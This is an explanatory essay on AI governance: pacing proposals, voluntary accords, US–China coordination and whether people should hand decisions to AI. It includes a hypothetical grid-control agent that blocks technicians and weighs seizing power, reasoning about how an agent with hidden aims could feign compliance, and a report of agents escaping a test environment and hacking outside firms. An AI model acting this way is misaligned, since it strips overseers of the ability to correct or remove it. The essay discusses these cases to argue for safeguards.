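### Rules for every competitor

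A large enough penalty makes caution the better choice for each firm, as in the game where firms pay a charge for dropping review. Liability for damage could serve as that penalty. It lets firms find the cheapest safeguards, but courts have to trace the harm to someone, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Mandatory outside testing can prevent some damage before it happens, and it delays every competitor the law covers.

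Some developers have asked for rules of this kind. In June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

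An open letter from frontier lab employees asked the American government to help build the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, which made it easier to sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz defended starting early, arguing that companies and governments that wait until they need to coordinate may be too late or have only much worse options.

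Amodei went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow down so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a possible law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model's training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

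It is important for laws to cover AI companies' internal use of their models, because a seizure of power could begin inside a laboratory. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI consider their companies' strongest internal models too dangerous to release. A law that applied only to products on sale would not cover those models.

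Amodei also proposed a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a much more capable model could help improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. Lifland (2026) estimated the effects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
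|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the law also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is stricter than Amodei's proposal.

Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait because research continues with the old model. If the new model would make research 50% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by less than five days, since the new model would take about nine days to do the same work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude arriving as AI improves itself. Even if all progress stopped during each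 wait, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days.

Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Investors do not seem to have minded, as Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement, though many things can move a share price in a day. A delay this small may do very little harm to the company that goes first, and a rival would gain little by refusing to follow.

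Amodei thinks companies can sometimes profit from being the first to adopt a responsible practice. When such a practice leads people to accept a job at Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. He calls this a "race to the top". It is a plausible way to spread practices that staff can see and care about. But he admits that a commercial race to the bottom is also very real, and that his strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead speeds up everyone else. In an essay that VandeHei and Allen quote, he writes that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

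David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller ones. He argues that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The concern about costs is reasonable. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend half. A law could exempt models below some level of capability, although VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and modify.

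OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's proposal, defends competition because it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But it also calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, but a threshold that moves as people become more capable would restrain a developer only if someone else decided when the developer had reached it.

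So far, the companies have made promises to the government instead. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as voluntary commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

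After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the companies. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. Each should also announce by then a process for controls that, among other things, stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards, and an independent board committee should have met to review compliance. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, mentions no penalty for missing a deadline. An auditor could make broken promises easier to notice, but the companies choose and pay the auditors.

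| Measure | Whom it binds at home | Whom it binds abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic, for as long as it chooses | Nobody |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by promise only | Nobody |
| An American law like Amodei's | Every developer the law covers | Foreign companies only where they do business in the United States |
| An agreement with China | American developers, if Congress or the White House enforces it | Chinese developers, if their government enforces it and others can verify this |

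Only the first two exist. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Democrats take control of Congress in January and may pass their own law, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) suggests that the White House may be unreceptive.

How much an American law could achieve alone depends on how far American developers are ahead of China's. A five-month delay would leave them in front if they led by eight months, but behind if they led by four. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than any American lead, so the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show that the country was serious, and resume it only if negotiations failed.

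Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed the two governments' new hotline for reporting incidents. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. Countries could agree on a principle more easily than on inspections of each other's data centres, but only inspections would give a cautious country reason to believe that its rivals were also waiting.

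### Power that people can take back

Even if competition forces people to delegate, they could keep the ability to reverse it. The electricity ministry lost that ability when it closed its control rooms and let 370 operators go. Keeping them would have cost $55.5 million a year, assuming $150,000 each. With them, removing the agent might have meant two days of rationed power instead of six months. If rationing costs $200 million a day and there is a 1% chance each year of having to remove the agent, keeping the operators avoids an average loss of about $356 million a year.

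The ministry should therefore have kept its operators. But there is a 90% chance that it would go ten years without needing them, and during that time a neighbouring country that had dismissed its own would look more efficient. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist the pressure to remove people. A regulator could require every grid company to keep enough trained staff, much as banks have to hold capital they rarely need. Like any common rule, this would have to come before most firms had let their staff go. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so such rules might weaken just as they became necessary.

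Staff also need practice and a good understanding of the system they would take over. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears nobody will understand finance, politics or science within 5 to 20 years. To test whether people can cope, a ministry could run its grid without the agent for one day every three months. The result would not depend on the agent's motives. The test would provide less evidence about whether the agent would accept permanent removal, because an agent with a hidden aim could step aside for a day if it expected to return.

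Trained staff and an independent off switch also make seizure less attractive to a misaligned system. In the earlier illustration, a system that was losing its position valued cooperation at only 0.1, so a 50% chance of success was enough for it to attempt seizure. If people could cut that chance to 5%, it would cooperate even while losing its position. To do that, the ministry would have had to keep repair crews and staff passes out of the agent's control from the start, since the agent used both to keep technicians away.

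An agent's access can be set to expire unless a person renews it. The agent's authority over the gas pipelines could have ended this way after 30 days, with the passwords changed so that any copies it had kept would no longer work. A firm that works this way will suffer interruptions that its competitors avoid, because someone will sometimes forget a renewal. The limits also fail if an agent can get past the computer security that enforces them. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios.

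### How much should people hand over?

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should want to keep making every important decision. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees think humanity will hand over authority safely, and in many cases should.

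Mills also cited earlier remarks by Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. The remark about weapons is the competition argument applied to war. Amodei has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

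Leaders of rival companies objected to this outlook without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had already criticised what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will sideline humans. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) describes a Harvard lecture in which he said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. That belief could help cause the outcome, since a company that expects its rivals to hand over control has less reason to keep control itself.

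Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should answer to legitimate democratic processes and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and named cases where even automating tasks should slow or stop. He accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). An Anthropic spokesperson said the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

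Axios, which published Mills's report, stands by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the topic in his reply.

The companies' statements differ more than their actions. All of them sell systems that automate longer and longer tasks, and both Altman and Amodei say people must stay in control. Amodei's distinction is useful, but it may not hold if AI is given more and more tasks. A city could let AI plan its bus routes, allocate its housing and draft its budget without ever deciding to let AI govern, and the elected council might end up approving whatever the AI proposed.

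There is still a strong case for delegating some decisions. Mills reports that supporters cite self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once the evidence shows that the cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose each year of delay in handing over the driving would lead to 10,000 avoidable deaths. Counting only people alive today, preventing those deaths would outweigh an added risk of human extinction of up to about one in 800,000 a year. Cars that can only drive probably add less risk than that.

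A country could let AI drive its cars without putting it in command of the police or army. Giving it that command could add far more risk than letting it drive, and a good safety record on the roads would be no evidence of how it would use that power.
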